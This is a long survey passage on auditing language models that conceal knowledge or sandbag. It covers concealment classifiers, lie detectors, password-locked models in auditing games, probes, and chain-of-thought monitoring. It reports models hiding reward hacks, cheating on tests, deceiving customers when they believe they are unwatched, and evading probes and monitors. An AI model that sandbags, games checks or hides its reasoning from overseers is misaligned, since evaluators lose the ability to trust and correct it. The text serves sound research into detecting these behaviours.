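Researchers trained or prompted language models to hide what they knew about one of five topics, such as athletes or wars, unless the user gave a password. They then gave the models story ideas unrelated to the hidden topic and trained a classifier to tell the resulting stories from those of the unmodified models.

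The classifier detected concealment produced by training with more than 95% accuracy, even for models and topics it had not seen before. Its accuracy was 63% for concealment produced by a prompt. There it never exceeded 73%, even in the easiest case, when it had trained on stories from the model being tested, and it usually failed with new models and topics.

The classifier may not have learned to recognise concealment. The training made the models' stories less fluent and more repetitive, with an average of 228 different three-word sequences, compared with 314 for models that had only received an instruction. Ashok and colleagues think this damage explains why the training was so easy to detect. The classifier might have been just as likely to flag a model trained equally clumsily to write in rhyme. They could not rule this out because they compared the concealing models only with the originals,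 and not with models trained in the same way for a harmless purpose. The same doubt applies to the models that had only received an instruction, since the originals had no extra instruction of any kind.

An auditor can collect many stories from the same model, run a classifier on each, and take the majority verdict. If each verdict were right 63% of the time, independently of the others, a vote over 101 stories would be right more than 99% of the time. But a classifier that mistakes a model's ordinary style for a sign of concealment will repeat that error across the model's stories, and collecting more of them will not correct it.

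Ashok and colleagues also asked ten computer science students to judge stories from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that was hiding what it knew about athletes. (Parameters are roughly the same as weights, and their number is the usual measure of a model's size.) After studying labelled examples, the students judged ten stories for each method of concealment, prompting and training. They were right 64% of the time for prompting and 70% for training.

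The students rarely agreed on which stories were suspicious. On a standard scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.03 for the prompted model and 0.22 for the trained one. Weak judges would agree this little even if every story contained a faint sign. Two people who are each right 64% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, will agree on only 54% of stories, which is about 0.08 on the same scale if half the stories come from each kind of model. But with ten students and one model, the study can show little more than that people sometimes notice something.

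The classifiers failed completely on the largest models (Llama3-70B, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5) when these were prompted to conceal. Even in the easiest condition, where Ashok and colleagues trained the classifier on stories from the same model it was tested on, it gave every story the same label. Using a classifier with 8 or 70 billion parameters instead of 1 billion did not help. Across six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, prompted concealment also became harder to detect as the models grew, while concealment learned through training stayed easy to detect.

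One kind of classifier found nothing it could use, but a different tester might find something, just as a classifier often caught the Battleship pretenders whom human judges missed.

### Why size had opposite effects

Holtzman and West found that larger models leaked more. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no leaks, but readers were right 84% of the time with the 70-billion-parameter version. With Google's Gemma 3 models, readers' accuracy rose from 59% at 4 billion parameters to 83% or 84% at 12 and 27 billion.

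The results do not contradict each other, because the testers were looking for different things and had different information. In the tests of size, Holtzman and West's reader had a word to look for. A story about an orchestra is good evidence for "violin" when the alternative is "invoice". It is almost no use to an auditor with no candidate words, since models with nothing to hide also write about orchestras. Ashok and colleagues' classifier had no candidate words either.

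Holtzman and West's reader also had a matched text for comparison. Both stories came from the same model under the same instruction and differed only in the secret word, so the reader could ignore features common to all the model's stories. The classifier judged one story at a time, so it had to rely, in effect, on what it had learned about how an honest story from that model would look.

The secrets also differed. In a prompt a few lines long, a single word such as "lighthouse" is the most vivid thing the model has to write about, whereas a rule against discussing athletes matters only when someone asks about athletes. Ashok and colleagues also supplied the idea for each story. Holtzman and West let the model choose its own subject, and much of the leak seems to have come from that choice.

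The researchers' explanations for the effect of size are conjecture. Holtzman and West suggest that larger models keep track of the prompt better over a long text and can write a wider variety of stories, so a small influence more often changes which story they write. More generally, they think a model has to attend to a word in order to avoid it, and has too little randomness of its own to hide the traces. The decoy results fit the first idea but do not test it directly. Ashok and colleagues guess that better concealment is one of many abilities that emerge as models grow, and say they have not tried to explain it.

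Part of Holtzman and West's trend may also come from differences in the models' reading ability. The two researchers normally had each model read its own stories, and a 3-billion-parameter model might miss clues that a larger one would catch. Opus matched DeepSeek's stories to the right words 87% of the time, against 78% for DeepSeek itself. To separate the explanations, someone could give a strong reader the name of a hidden topic and two of GPT-5's stories, and ask which one GPT-5 wrote while hiding that topic. If the reader did well, the stories would still contain traces that Ashok and colleagues' classifier missed.

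### The lie detector that asked unrelated questions

An earlier study, *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023), had made black-box detection look much easier. The researchers first got a model to lie, which they defined as giving a wrong answer to a question it normally answers correctly. They then asked it 48 fixed yes-or-no questions unrelated to the lie. Some were about lying, some were about plain facts, and some were nonsense, such as whether "swift idea quakes" are green. After each question, they reset the conversation to just after the lie. A simple formula weighed the 48 answers and gave the probability that the model had lied.

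The formula was fitted to lies that GPT-3.5 had been instructed to tell. It distinguished GPT-3.5's lies from its honest answers almost perfectly, even on new subjects. It also worked on several other models without adjustment. For example, it gave a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer 88% of the time for Alpaca and 80% for Vicuna.

The results were weaker when nobody had told the model to lie. In role-plays where lying was merely useful, such as selling a dog of an unhealthy breed, a lie outscored an honest answer 76% of the time. When the model gave a wrong answer to agree with the user, this fell to 42%, worse than guessing. The result for one of the five versions of a small LLaMA model trained to lie was also worse than guessing, at 46%.

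Pacchiardi and colleagues noticed that the detector's score closely followed the probability that the model would lie again in its next reply. The detector could even falsely flag a model that had been told to lie but had not yet done so. It may therefore have been picking up a general readiness to lie rather than the lie itself. A secret-keeper who hides one fact and answers everything else honestly lacks that readiness. But the detector did very well when GPT-3.5 had to lie about only one topic. The researchers warned that more capable liars might behave differently.

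Later tests supported the warning. When Ashok and colleagues tried the method on models that hid a topic but had not just told a lie, it wrongly flagged the honest version of Llama3-70B. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested the method more fairly by fitting it separately to each model and using the probabilities each model gave to "yes" and "no" instead of just its answers. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing scores 50%.

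The method scored between 74% and 94% on lies that a prompt had asked for, depending on the model, and tended to do better with more capable models. But its median score was 50% on models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to hide something, compared with 85% for prompted lies on the same underlying models. It also scored 51% on a model that was prompted, rather than trained, to use the user's gender while denying any knowledge of it.

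The 50% figure slightly exaggerates the failure. A randomly chosen lie still scored higher than a randomly chosen honest answer 62% of the time, so the scores held some evidence of lying, but the cut-off Cooney and colleagues had chosen beforehand was in the wrong place. A tester has no good way to choose a better one without known lies from the model under test.

A detector can also fail because the model isn't lying. A model trained to say something false may have come to believe it, or may say it as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues looked at seven earlier families of such models and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. In their own tests, they kept only the runs where the model's written reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. This makes the method's failure more convincing, though both models they trained came from the Qwen family.

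### Models told to do badly

A person who scores far below chance on a forced-choice test must know many of the answers. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether the same method would catch language models sandbagging, which means deliberately scoring below their ability. Three small models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, each answered 500 questions in each of four subjects under four sets of instructions, for a total of 24,000 answers. Each question had ten options, so guessing would get 10% right.

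When Cacioli told the models to deliberately answer as if they were much weaker, none of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored below chance. The lowest score was Llama's 15.6% in law. Qwen and Phi gave mostly the same answers as they had without the instruction. Llama did get worse, but it did so by favouring certain letters rather than by avoiding right answers. It picked E 32% of the time and F 26% of the time, regardless of which option was right.

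Two of the models could score below chance when given a different instruction, to pick the option least likely to be correct. Phi scored between 3% and 8%, and Qwen scored between 2% and 5% in three subjects but 12% in law. Llama scored at least 10% in every subject. So Qwen and Phi had the knowledge to avoid right answers, but did not use it when told simply to do badly.

Picking the least likely option is easier than it sounds, because a model need only recognise one bad answer out of ten. Avoiding known answers lowers the score much less when the model knows little. In law and physics, the models normally got only 26% to 34% right, and some of those answers must have been lucky guesses. A model that avoided every answer it knew and guessed on the other questions would still have scored about 8%. With 500 questions and Cacioli's strict threshold, the test would usually have failed to detect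 this.

Llama's tendency to choose E and F might have come from the questions, because the options were always in the same order. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this by reordering the options. Llama chose E for 51% of questions in the original order and 50% in the new one. Its accuracy was 72% when the right answer was at E, far above its honest score of 38%, and 4% when the right answer was at A. Its choice of letter on individual questions changed quite often, and the study's main planned test was inconclusive, but its overall preference was very stable.

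In a third study, *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation*, Cacioli (2026) told two 8-billion-parameter Llama models to work out the right answer and then choose a different one. This should have produced scores well below chance, but the models scored 10% and 13%, much like a guesser. One chose option I for 99.9% of the questions and the other for 87%. Both had also chosen I every time in a control test whose prompt specified the answer format but contained no question.

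These models had hidden their knowledge very well by accident. If a model answers "I" to every question, its answers contain no information about what it knows, just as Opus's joke contained none about its word. The pattern is still suspicious, because someone who was really guessing would vary the answers. A tester who counted the letters would notice it, but could not tell whether the model was concealing knowledge, had misunderstood the instruction or had nothing to conceal. Cacioli also points out that nobody knows how often an innocent prompt would produce the same pattern, and that a more sophisticated model would probably not use favourite letters.

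### Comparing a model with its own past

None of Cacioli's models had more than 8 billion parameters. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, covered far more models, although what they tested was caution, not knowledge. They collected up to 192 models' responses to safety tests, which ask, for example, whether a model will refuse a harmful request. They then gave each model a single number θ for its ability and each question a difficulty b and a sharpness a, so that the probability of passing the question is

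1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

If a is 1, a model will pass a question 88% of the time when its ability θ is two units above the question's difficulty, and 12% of the time when θ is two units below. A model is unlikely to fail many easy questions while passing hard ones, whatever its value of θ.

To imitate sandbagging, the researchers told models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. Sometimes the instruction applied only to one category of harm, or only when a certain phrase appeared. The researchers set the test's threshold so that 10% of ordinary models would fail. The test then caught 80% to 100% of the cases where the instruction was limited in these ways, but only 35% of those where it applied to every question. At the 35% rate, a tester who thought a model had a 30% chance of sandbagging would raise that estimate to 60% if the model failed the test.

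Sandbagging on every question is harder to catch because it raises θ, which makes the answers look like those of an honest but more cautious model, and such models exist. Without a baseline, the two are hard to tell apart, but a tester who has measured the same model before can see that its θ has jumped. Using an earlier measurement, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caught 84% of these cases, and the two methods together caught 94% to 97% of sandbagging cases of all kinds.

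The comparison requires an earlier measurement taken when the model was not sandbagging, because a model that has sandbagged since its first test will show no change. The researchers also used only prompts, and say they have not tried the method on a model trained to evade it.

None of these studies of hiding and sandbagging tested Claude Fable 5.2, whose behaviour changed so much when a line in its prompt mentioned a benchmark. Holtzman and West's newest models were Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and Cooney and colleagues used only models with downloadable weights. A newer model might give away more or less than these did. The results on model size conflict, so they give little reason to expect either.

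### A test for a perfectly rational sandbagger

A tester who could calculate exactly how a sandbagger would behave would not need examples of sandbagging. Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025) calculated this for an imaginary agent in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*. They used a version of the bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses between actions with uncertain rewards.

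The agent goes through a safety evaluation of 50 rounds. In each round it picks one of five actions and receives a score from 0 (totally safe) to 90 (extremely dangerous). Its goal is to get high scores, but if its total reaches a limit, the evaluators shut it down and it loses everything. If it stays below the limit, they release it, and it can do as it likes for a further period. The agent's favourite action scores 90 in three quarters of rounds. Its weakest action scores 0 in 95% of rounds and 90 in 1%.

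Dyer and colleagues worked out the best policy for such a sandbagger and compared it with that of an incompetent agent, which always takes the weakest action. Their test calculates the likelihood ratio of the two policies from the observed scores. If the sandbagger takes its favourite action in a single round and scores 90, that round multiplies the odds of sandbagging over incompetence by 75.

In simulations, the test was almost perfect when the limit was 500 points, because the agent could misbehave for a while before reaching it, and did. When the limit was 100 points and the agent expected 100 rounds of freedom afterwards, the test was almost useless, because the agent had to behave almost exactly like an incompetent one. With a limit of 100, the evaluators would also shut down more than half of the harmless agents. By Dyer and colleagues' figures, an agent that always took the weakest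 action would still reach 100 points by bad luck about 55% of the time.

To do the calculation, the tester must know how likely each score is under each action, what limit the agent believes in, and how long the agent expects to be free afterwards. The calculation also assumes that the agent follows the best policy exactly and that an incompetent agent always takes the weakest action, whereas real models are incompetent in many different ways. Dyer and colleagues did not test any language models, and Cacioli noted in April 2026 that the method had still not been tried outside simulation.

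Dyer and colleagues suggest that evaluators could keep the agent from knowing how strict the limit is, or that a long period of freedom might follow. An agent that expects a generous limit or a short release has less reason to hold back, so its sandbagging is easier to see. They admit that an agent that knew about the test could change its behaviour to pass it. If it took the weakest action in all 50 rounds, its scores would have the same distribution as an incompetent agent's. It would lose only the points it could have collected during the evaluation, a small loss if it expects a long period of freedom.

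## Auditing models trained to deny what they know

Auditors of real language models can often do more than record scores, and more than an investigator can do to a man who may know the code to a safe.

An auditor can reset a model, copy it and ask it the same question thousands of times, so he can measure π(a | h) at any history he likes instead of guessing at it from one reply. A thousand copies could finish the six-hour test for hesitation in under a minute. This gives the auditor more replies to study, but it is still only evidence from conversation.

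An auditor can go further by writing part of the model's answer. A language model continues whatever text it receives, so the auditor can start its reply with "The code is" and let it finish, which is impossible with a person. This adds histories in which the model has already begun to confess. A perfect imitator of ignorance would complete the sentence with a random code, as an ignorant model might, so this works only if the people who trained the model to hide the secret neglected such histories.

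An auditor who can retrain a copy of the model can change its policy and see what it then writes. This may not require access to the model's internals, since some companies let customers retrain models they cannot download. An auditor who reads the model's internal states no longer depends on what the model writes.

### Three families of models with secrets

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* compares several of these methods. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained three families of models to use a fact while denying that they knew it:

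- The secret-word models give hints about a word, such as "gold", but never say it. The word itself appears nowhere in their training data.
- The hidden-instruction model receives a second instruction with each request, written in Base64, a standard way of encoding text. It follows the instruction, for example by replying in the style of a telegram, but will not reveal it.
- The gender models write replies that suit a female user or, in another version, a male one.

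A smaller language model acted as the auditor. It was told what kind of secret to look for and was given one request, one reply and whatever a particular method had extracted. It had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction, and GPT-4 rated how close the best of the five was to the real instruction.

The researchers tried four ways of reading internal states. A language model processes text in layers, and its last step turns the final layer's state into probabilities for the next word. The "logit lens" applies that step to a middle layer instead, which gives a list of words the model seems likely to produce. A second method lists the words whose numerical representations are closest to the middle layer's state. The other two use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the state down into thousands of features. One gives the auditor written descriptions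 of the most informative features, and the other gives the words most similar to them. The researchers chose these features by multiplying each feature's strength by log(1/d), where d is the fraction of the time the feature is active in general. A feature active 1% of the time counts nearly seven times as much as an equally strong one active half the time.

The table shows the auditor's scores out of 100 when the request was a direct attempt to get the secret out of the model.

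| What the auditor received | Secret word | Hidden instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply alone | 1 | 13 | 50 |
| Also words from the logit lens | 4 | 21 | 66 |
| Also words closest to the internal state | 3 | 52 | 58 |
| Also descriptions of features | 1 | 26 | 87 |
| Also words similar to the features | 3 | 42 | 61 |
| Also the end of a reply that the researchers had begun | 4 | 96 | 95 |
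| Also the end of a user's message that they had begun | 7 | 97 | 98 |

The last method has the model write the user's side of the conversation. The researchers reasoned that secrecy training mainly affects what the model says as the assistant, so it may not keep the secret when it speaks as the user. Adding random noise to the model's internal states, or showing it many examples of assistants giving away secrets, helped very little.

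The gender result is convincing because the scores average over male and female models, so a method that always produced the same gender would score 50. The 96 and 97 for the hidden instruction are less impressive. Anyone with a Base64 decoder could have read the instruction, and the researchers had to pick an auditor too weak to decode it. The model could already decode some Base64 before they trained it, so it may have used that skill as well as its secret knowledge to finish the sentence.

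All the methods nearly failed against the secret-word models. Training had strongly suppressed the English word, and the models revealed it more often when the researchers asked for it in another language.

The internal readings did far better on the secret word when the auditor made an ordinary request, such as asking for a hint. The auditor then scored 42 from the reply alone, and three of the four readings raised the score to 84 or 85. As a control, Cywiński and colleagues took the same readings from the original model, which had never learned the word. Those readings lowered the score to between 9 and 30, so the useful information had come from the model's knowledge of the secret and not from the hint.

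Such an experiment can easily overstate how well a method works. In an earlier draft, the researchers trained the secret-word and gender models only on material about the secret. The secret then showed in the models' internal states whatever the topic, which made the readings look unrealistically good. For the final version, they mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation.

### A secret the model never uses

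All three families of models act on their secrets, so their behaviour differs from that of a model that does not know the secret. In one training example for the gender models, about how much iron a user needs, the female version recommends 18 milligrams a day and the male version 8. An auditor who thought to ask about iron could discover the secret without any special method. Cywiński and colleagues admit that a longer conversation might uncover the secrets of all their models, which makes it hard to show that auditors need more sophisticated methods.

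The results apply only partly to a model that never acts on what it knows. The case for reading internal states rests on the premise that a model must represent a secret in order to use it. A secret the model never uses might stay in its weights without ever becoming active. When the secret-word models gave a hint, they were using the word, and the readings usually found it. When they refused a direct demand, they could do so without activating the word, and the readings almost never found it. With the gender models, however, feature descriptions worked about as well during refusals (87) as on ordinary requests (85), perhaps because it is hard to process the question "What is my gender?" without activating the answer.

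Beginning the model's reply for it might still work on a model that never uses its secret in ordinary conversation. But the result shows a gap in these particular models' training. Someone who wanted to close that gap could train a model on half-written confessions too.

### An auditing game

A password-locked model comes closer to the perfect secret-keeper. Its trainers give it examples of good answers to prompts that contain the password and poor answers to prompts that do not. They can then prove that the ability is present by supplying the password. An auditor without the password, like someone facing the combination lock, has no sign of whether there is anything to find.

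In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) used such models to test auditors. A "red team" of three or four people prepared five models, called Baobab, Cedar, Maple, Oak and Yew. Cedar and Oak were sandbaggers. To count as one, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one test. The other three were harmless, though the red team could give them odd habits. Maple, for example, sometimes switched languages while reasoning. A "blue team" of similar size had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests. For comparison, it also had a small Llama model that it knew to be harmless.

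The red team had trained both sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model. In one test, the models had to count the musical instruments in a list that included five trombones and four chairs. Cedar gave the correct answer, 11, when it had its password, but answered 8 without it, in a reply that looked like genuine confusion. The weaker model answered 6.

The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and training probes. It classified one of the five models correctly. It said it would be happy to deploy only Cedar, and it put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for each of the harmless models. Someone tossing a coin for each model would get one or none right 19% of the time, so the result doesn't show that the team was worse than guessing, but it gives no sign that the team was better. The team may also have overstated its confidence, since the rules required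 at least 90% on a sandbagger to win.

The most instructive false alarm was Yew, an exact copy of the harmless comparison model, padded with layers that did nothing so that it looked larger. The blue team found some of its behaviour suspicious, such as repeating commands that had already failed, and gave it a 95% chance of sandbagging. The team had expected a larger model to be more capable, so it mistook real inability for pretence. An automated assistant made a similar mistake with Baobab when it read a score of 49.9% as a possible sign of deliberate mediocrity.

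Prompts designed to bring out hidden ability also misled the team. Some harmless models improved more than Cedar, sometimes after prompts that should have made no difference, such as Bible verses.

In an easier practice game, the red team had made two sandbaggers by having models learn from instructions to do badly. The same kinds of black-box method caught one of them, with no false alarms. So the failure came largely from the quality of the imitation and the distracting habits. Taylor and colleagues had only ten models and one blue team in total, too few to estimate how often such audits fail.

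### What one demonstration brings back

In the second phase, the blue team had 80 more person-hours and could retrain the models. For each test it tried, it took one question that a stronger model had answered well and trained the suspect model on that answer repeatedly. Cedar's scores rose above those it achieved with its password, and the team raised its estimate that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. The team didn't have time to try the method on the computer-security puzzles, the test where Oak was sandbagging. It classified two of the five models correctly. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that one demonstration would have raised Oak's score on those puzzles by about 35 points.

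A quick recovery suggests stored knowledge because one demonstration contains so little information. Training Cedar on one worked answer to a science question raised its score by 17 points on the security puzzles and by 41 points, to 100%, on noughts and crosses. That answer contained nothing about how to break into a computer or play noughts and crosses, so Cedar probably already had those skills.

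But a model can also learn from a demonstration. Most of the models, including harmless ones, became almost perfect at noughts and crosses after seeing one game. Their opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every time by repeating the demonstrated moves. Oak's recovery was probably partly learning too. The password raised its score on the security puzzles by only 13 points, so most of the 35-point recovery cannot have been ability hidden behind the password.

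To tell whether training revealed knowledge or taught it, an auditor needs to give the same training to a model that lacks the knowledge and measure its gain. For a fact, the control can be simple. Suppose an auditor trains a suspect model on one example in which an assistant gives out the code to some other safe, and the model then answers a question about this safe with 7294. The training did not contain those digits, and a blind guess would produce them once in 10,000 tries. Skills have no such built-in control. The harmless comparison model in the game improved by 10 points on one set of reasoning questions, and Baobab improved by 10 points on a set of difficult science questions. A suspect's gain means little unless it is clearly larger than gains like these.

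The blue team made this harder by measuring each model at several points during training and keeping the best result. Picking the best of several noisy scores makes even a model that has learned nothing appear to improve somewhat.

Even with a good control, recovery shows only that the model had the ability. The harmless comparison model presumably already had what it needed to gain its 10 points but had not been using it. Like the small models that ranked a right answer first but never produced it, it was not hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train a model on demonstrations before measuring it, which gives a better estimate of what the model can do, whether it was sandbagging or just performing poorly.

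Their advice depends on having a correct demonstration of the task on which the model is sandbagging. Training Oak on other tasks did not improve its performance on security puzzles, because it was sandbagging only on those. For an open-ended task such as research, there may be no correct answer to demonstrate. Password-locked models may also be easier to unlock than a model with its own reasons for holding back. Such a model might do well on whatever it recognised as training and keep sandbagging elsewhere.

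### Retraining a model to believe that nobody is watching

Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) used retraining in *Propensities Please* to change what a model believes about its situation. They studied what models are disposed to do rather than what they know, but the difficulty is the same, because a model that suspects it is being tested can behave well until the test is over.

In their simplest experiment, the researchers prompted Kimi K2.6 to care only about sales and to conceal this from its developers. A customer then asked about the drawbacks of a subscription. A memo in the prompt said that the monitoring system was out of order, but the model usually suspected a trap, and it withheld the drawbacks in only 11% of runs. After the researchers trained it on invented documents that made the memo believable, it withheld the drawbacks in 90% of runs.

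When the prompt did not contain the memo, the training hardly changed how often the model deceived customers. In a second experiment, where models could falsify data to reach a target, documents supporting one excuse for the lack of monitoring had little effect if the prompt used a different excuse. Both results suggest that the training had changed a specific belief rather than taught the models to deceive. A third experiment gave less clear evidence of this. After training, the share of attempts in which the model cheated on coding tasks rose from 39% to 100% when it was told that nobody was checking, but also from 3% to 32% when it was told that somebody was.

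Haroen and colleagues can in effect convince a model that no one is watching, whereas an investigator studying a person can only leave the room and hope the person acts as he would alone. They planted the hidden goal themselves, so they knew there was something to find. They treat a wider gap between watched and unwatched behaviour as evidence of concealment, but they don't treat the lack of a gap as evidence of honesty.

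### Probes in the auditing game

The blue team also looked inside the models. They told each model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character, gave it true or false statements, and trained a probe to distinguish the two kinds of internal state. They then ran the probe while the model took its tests.

Cedar's probe scores were high across many of the tests. After the game, Taylor and colleagues confirmed that the scores were lower when Cedar had its password, even after allowing for whether it had answered correctly. So the probe had picked up something about sandbagging that 160 hours of mostly black-box work had missed, but the blue team did not trust the probe enough to act on its scores.

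The blue team had some reason to be cautious about its probes. The red team had given Baobab and Oak a habit of using double negatives because it expected this to confuse probes, and it did. The blue team could see that the double negatives were setting off the probes but could not subtract the effect. On noughts and crosses, Cedar's probe indicated more deception in games where Cedar played properly than in games where it blundered on purpose, and nobody could explain why. To test the probes, the blue team told each model to sandbag and checked whether the probe's score went up. Oak's did not, so the team correctly ignored that probe, but this left it with no internal evidence about Oak.

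Sparse autoencoders gave equally ambiguous readings. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that a feature labelled as acknowledging possibly incorrect information was more active in Cedar during tests than during ordinary chat, which seems incriminating. But the most active feature in the original, honest Llama model during tests had a label about refusing an unethical request, although the model refused nothing. An auditor might well have accused a suspect model that showed the same result.

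### Two reporters that agree on everything anyone can check

A probe learns from examples that people have labelled, which creates a problem that more data would not fix. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, an American non-profit, called it the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Its example was a computer system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the camera will show. To predict well, the system has to track what happens in the vault. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a photograph of it in front of the lens, the camera still shows a diamond, but the system's internal state may well contain the fact that the diamond is gone.

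The owners want to know what the system knows, so they train a second component, a reporter, to read the internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They train it on cases where they are sure of the answer. Let s be the internal state and q the question. The training could produce either of two reporters:

- The translator, R₁(q, s), gives the answer that the internal state contains.
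- The human simulator, R₂(q, s), works out what a person watching the camera would believe and says that.

If people label every case in the training data correctly, R₁ and R₂ agree on all of them and get the same score. They differ when the photograph is in front of the lens, but the owners cannot add that case with the correct label unless they know about the photograph. The same problem arises with the two models that no finite set of test questions can separate, but here it affects a tool that was supposed to get around the limits of such tests.

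Mistakes in the data make the problem worse. If the owners were fooled in one of 1,000 training cases, they labelled that case "yes". The human simulator repeats their mistake and matches all 1,000 labels, while the translator matches only 999, so training favours the human simulator.

One natural remedy is to prefer whichever reporter is simpler. Putnam relied on something similar when he asked for a simple way to decode the V-waves. The Alignment Research Center objected that the translator need not be the simpler of the two. If the system represents the vault in terms quite unlike ours, translating them could be more complicated than imitating a person who looks at a screen.

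Auditors face the full problem only when they can't check the answer themselves, as when they ask whether a model's research proposal has a flaw that no human has noticed. By contrast, an investigator can try a code on the safe, whatever anyone believes, and Cywiński and colleagues knew the word "gold" because they had chosen it.

### How auditors check a reading

Since late 2025, researchers have gone beyond probes and word lists by training interpreter models, which answer questions in plain English about another model's internal states. These interpreters have recovered secrets that researchers had trained into models. Developers now also read the internal states of their most capable models. Anthropic did so in its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, and Google includes what it calls introspection probes among the safeguards that run while people use Gemini 4 Argon, its October 2026 model.

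A fluent interpreter is easier to understand than a list of words, and also easier to believe when it is wrong. It may guess a plausible answer from the surrounding text, which would make it a human simulator of a kind. Auditors have several ways of finding out:

1. They can run the same method on a model that lacks the secret, as Cywiński and colleagues did. If it gives the same answer, the answer did not come from the secret.
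2. They can test the method on knowledge they have planted themselves, where they know what it should find. This shows that the method works on planted secrets, which may be easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training.
3. They can strengthen or delete the internal feature in question and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the reading predicts. Taylor and colleagues suggest this as a source of stronger evidence than watching which features are active.
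4. They can check the content of the reading against the world, like a code on a safe.

The third check would have helped with the puzzling features in Cedar and in the original Llama. If deleting the feature about incorrect information had restored Cedar's score, there would have been more reason to trust that feature's label.

All four checks assume the model is not working against the method. Haroen and colleagues cite experiments in which models could, in some circumstances, control their internal states well enough to evade detection by probes. Internal readings, like Putnam's V-waves, are good evidence only while the model cannot control them.

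### Reasoning that a model writes down

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is also output, determined by the model's policy, and training can change it just as it changes an answer. An auditor can mistake it for a direct view of what happens inside the model.

A model's written reasoning often leaves out things that influenced its answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment from April 2025 in which researchers slipped hints into test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. When the researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers. Leaving out a hint is not quite the same as hiding it, though.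 Exame also cites later work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showing that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them.

A Google experiment shows how training can make this worse. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) discusses a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the extract quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with hacking became 61% rarer over the course of training, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

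An auditor who relied on the model's written reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. But if hacks became 26% more frequent, as the features that suggest them did, silent hacks roughly quadrupled. Reasoning with nothing suspicious in it also became weaker evidence that a solution was honest. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 30% chance that a solution is a hack, then finds nothing suspicious in the reasoning. If honest solutions never mention hacking, the chance falls to 5% at the start of training but only to 13% at the end.

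Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty could no longer affect the model's reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The model may have mentioned its hacks less without planning to conceal them, because it could avoid the penalised words and still take the shortcut.

An earlier OpenAI paper, *CoT Monitoring*, reports a similar result, though mild pressure on the models' written reasoning (their "chain of thought", or CoT) made them both more capable and better behaved. Under stronger pressure, they kept hacking at a significant rate but stopped revealing it. Google says that it avoids training against the monitors that read its models' reasoning, in a passage quoted in the commentary *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

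Written reasoning is most reliable when the model needs it to get the answer. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, discusses an experiment in which models had to solve hard science questions while making their reasoning appear to be about another subject. Two Gemini models could not fool the monitor without losing much of their accuracy. The same seems to hold for Argon. According to the commentary, it can often defeat monitoring when it has a motive, but does worse on hard tasks as a result.

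That protection weakens as models need to write out less of their reasoning. Inc. Russia reports that an OpenAI study of its models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra found that newer ones can increasingly solve hard problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has also found that a smaller model that reasons at length can perform as well as a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, though it takes more computing. Asking the model follow-up questions and reading its reasoning about them also makes monitoring easier.

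A model that checks another model's actions can miss more violations when it also sees the reasoning behind them. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, described by OpenAI and Exame, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's actions for violations. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's account includes neither an explanation for the difference nor the number of records. The reasoning may have supplied a believable excuse for each action.
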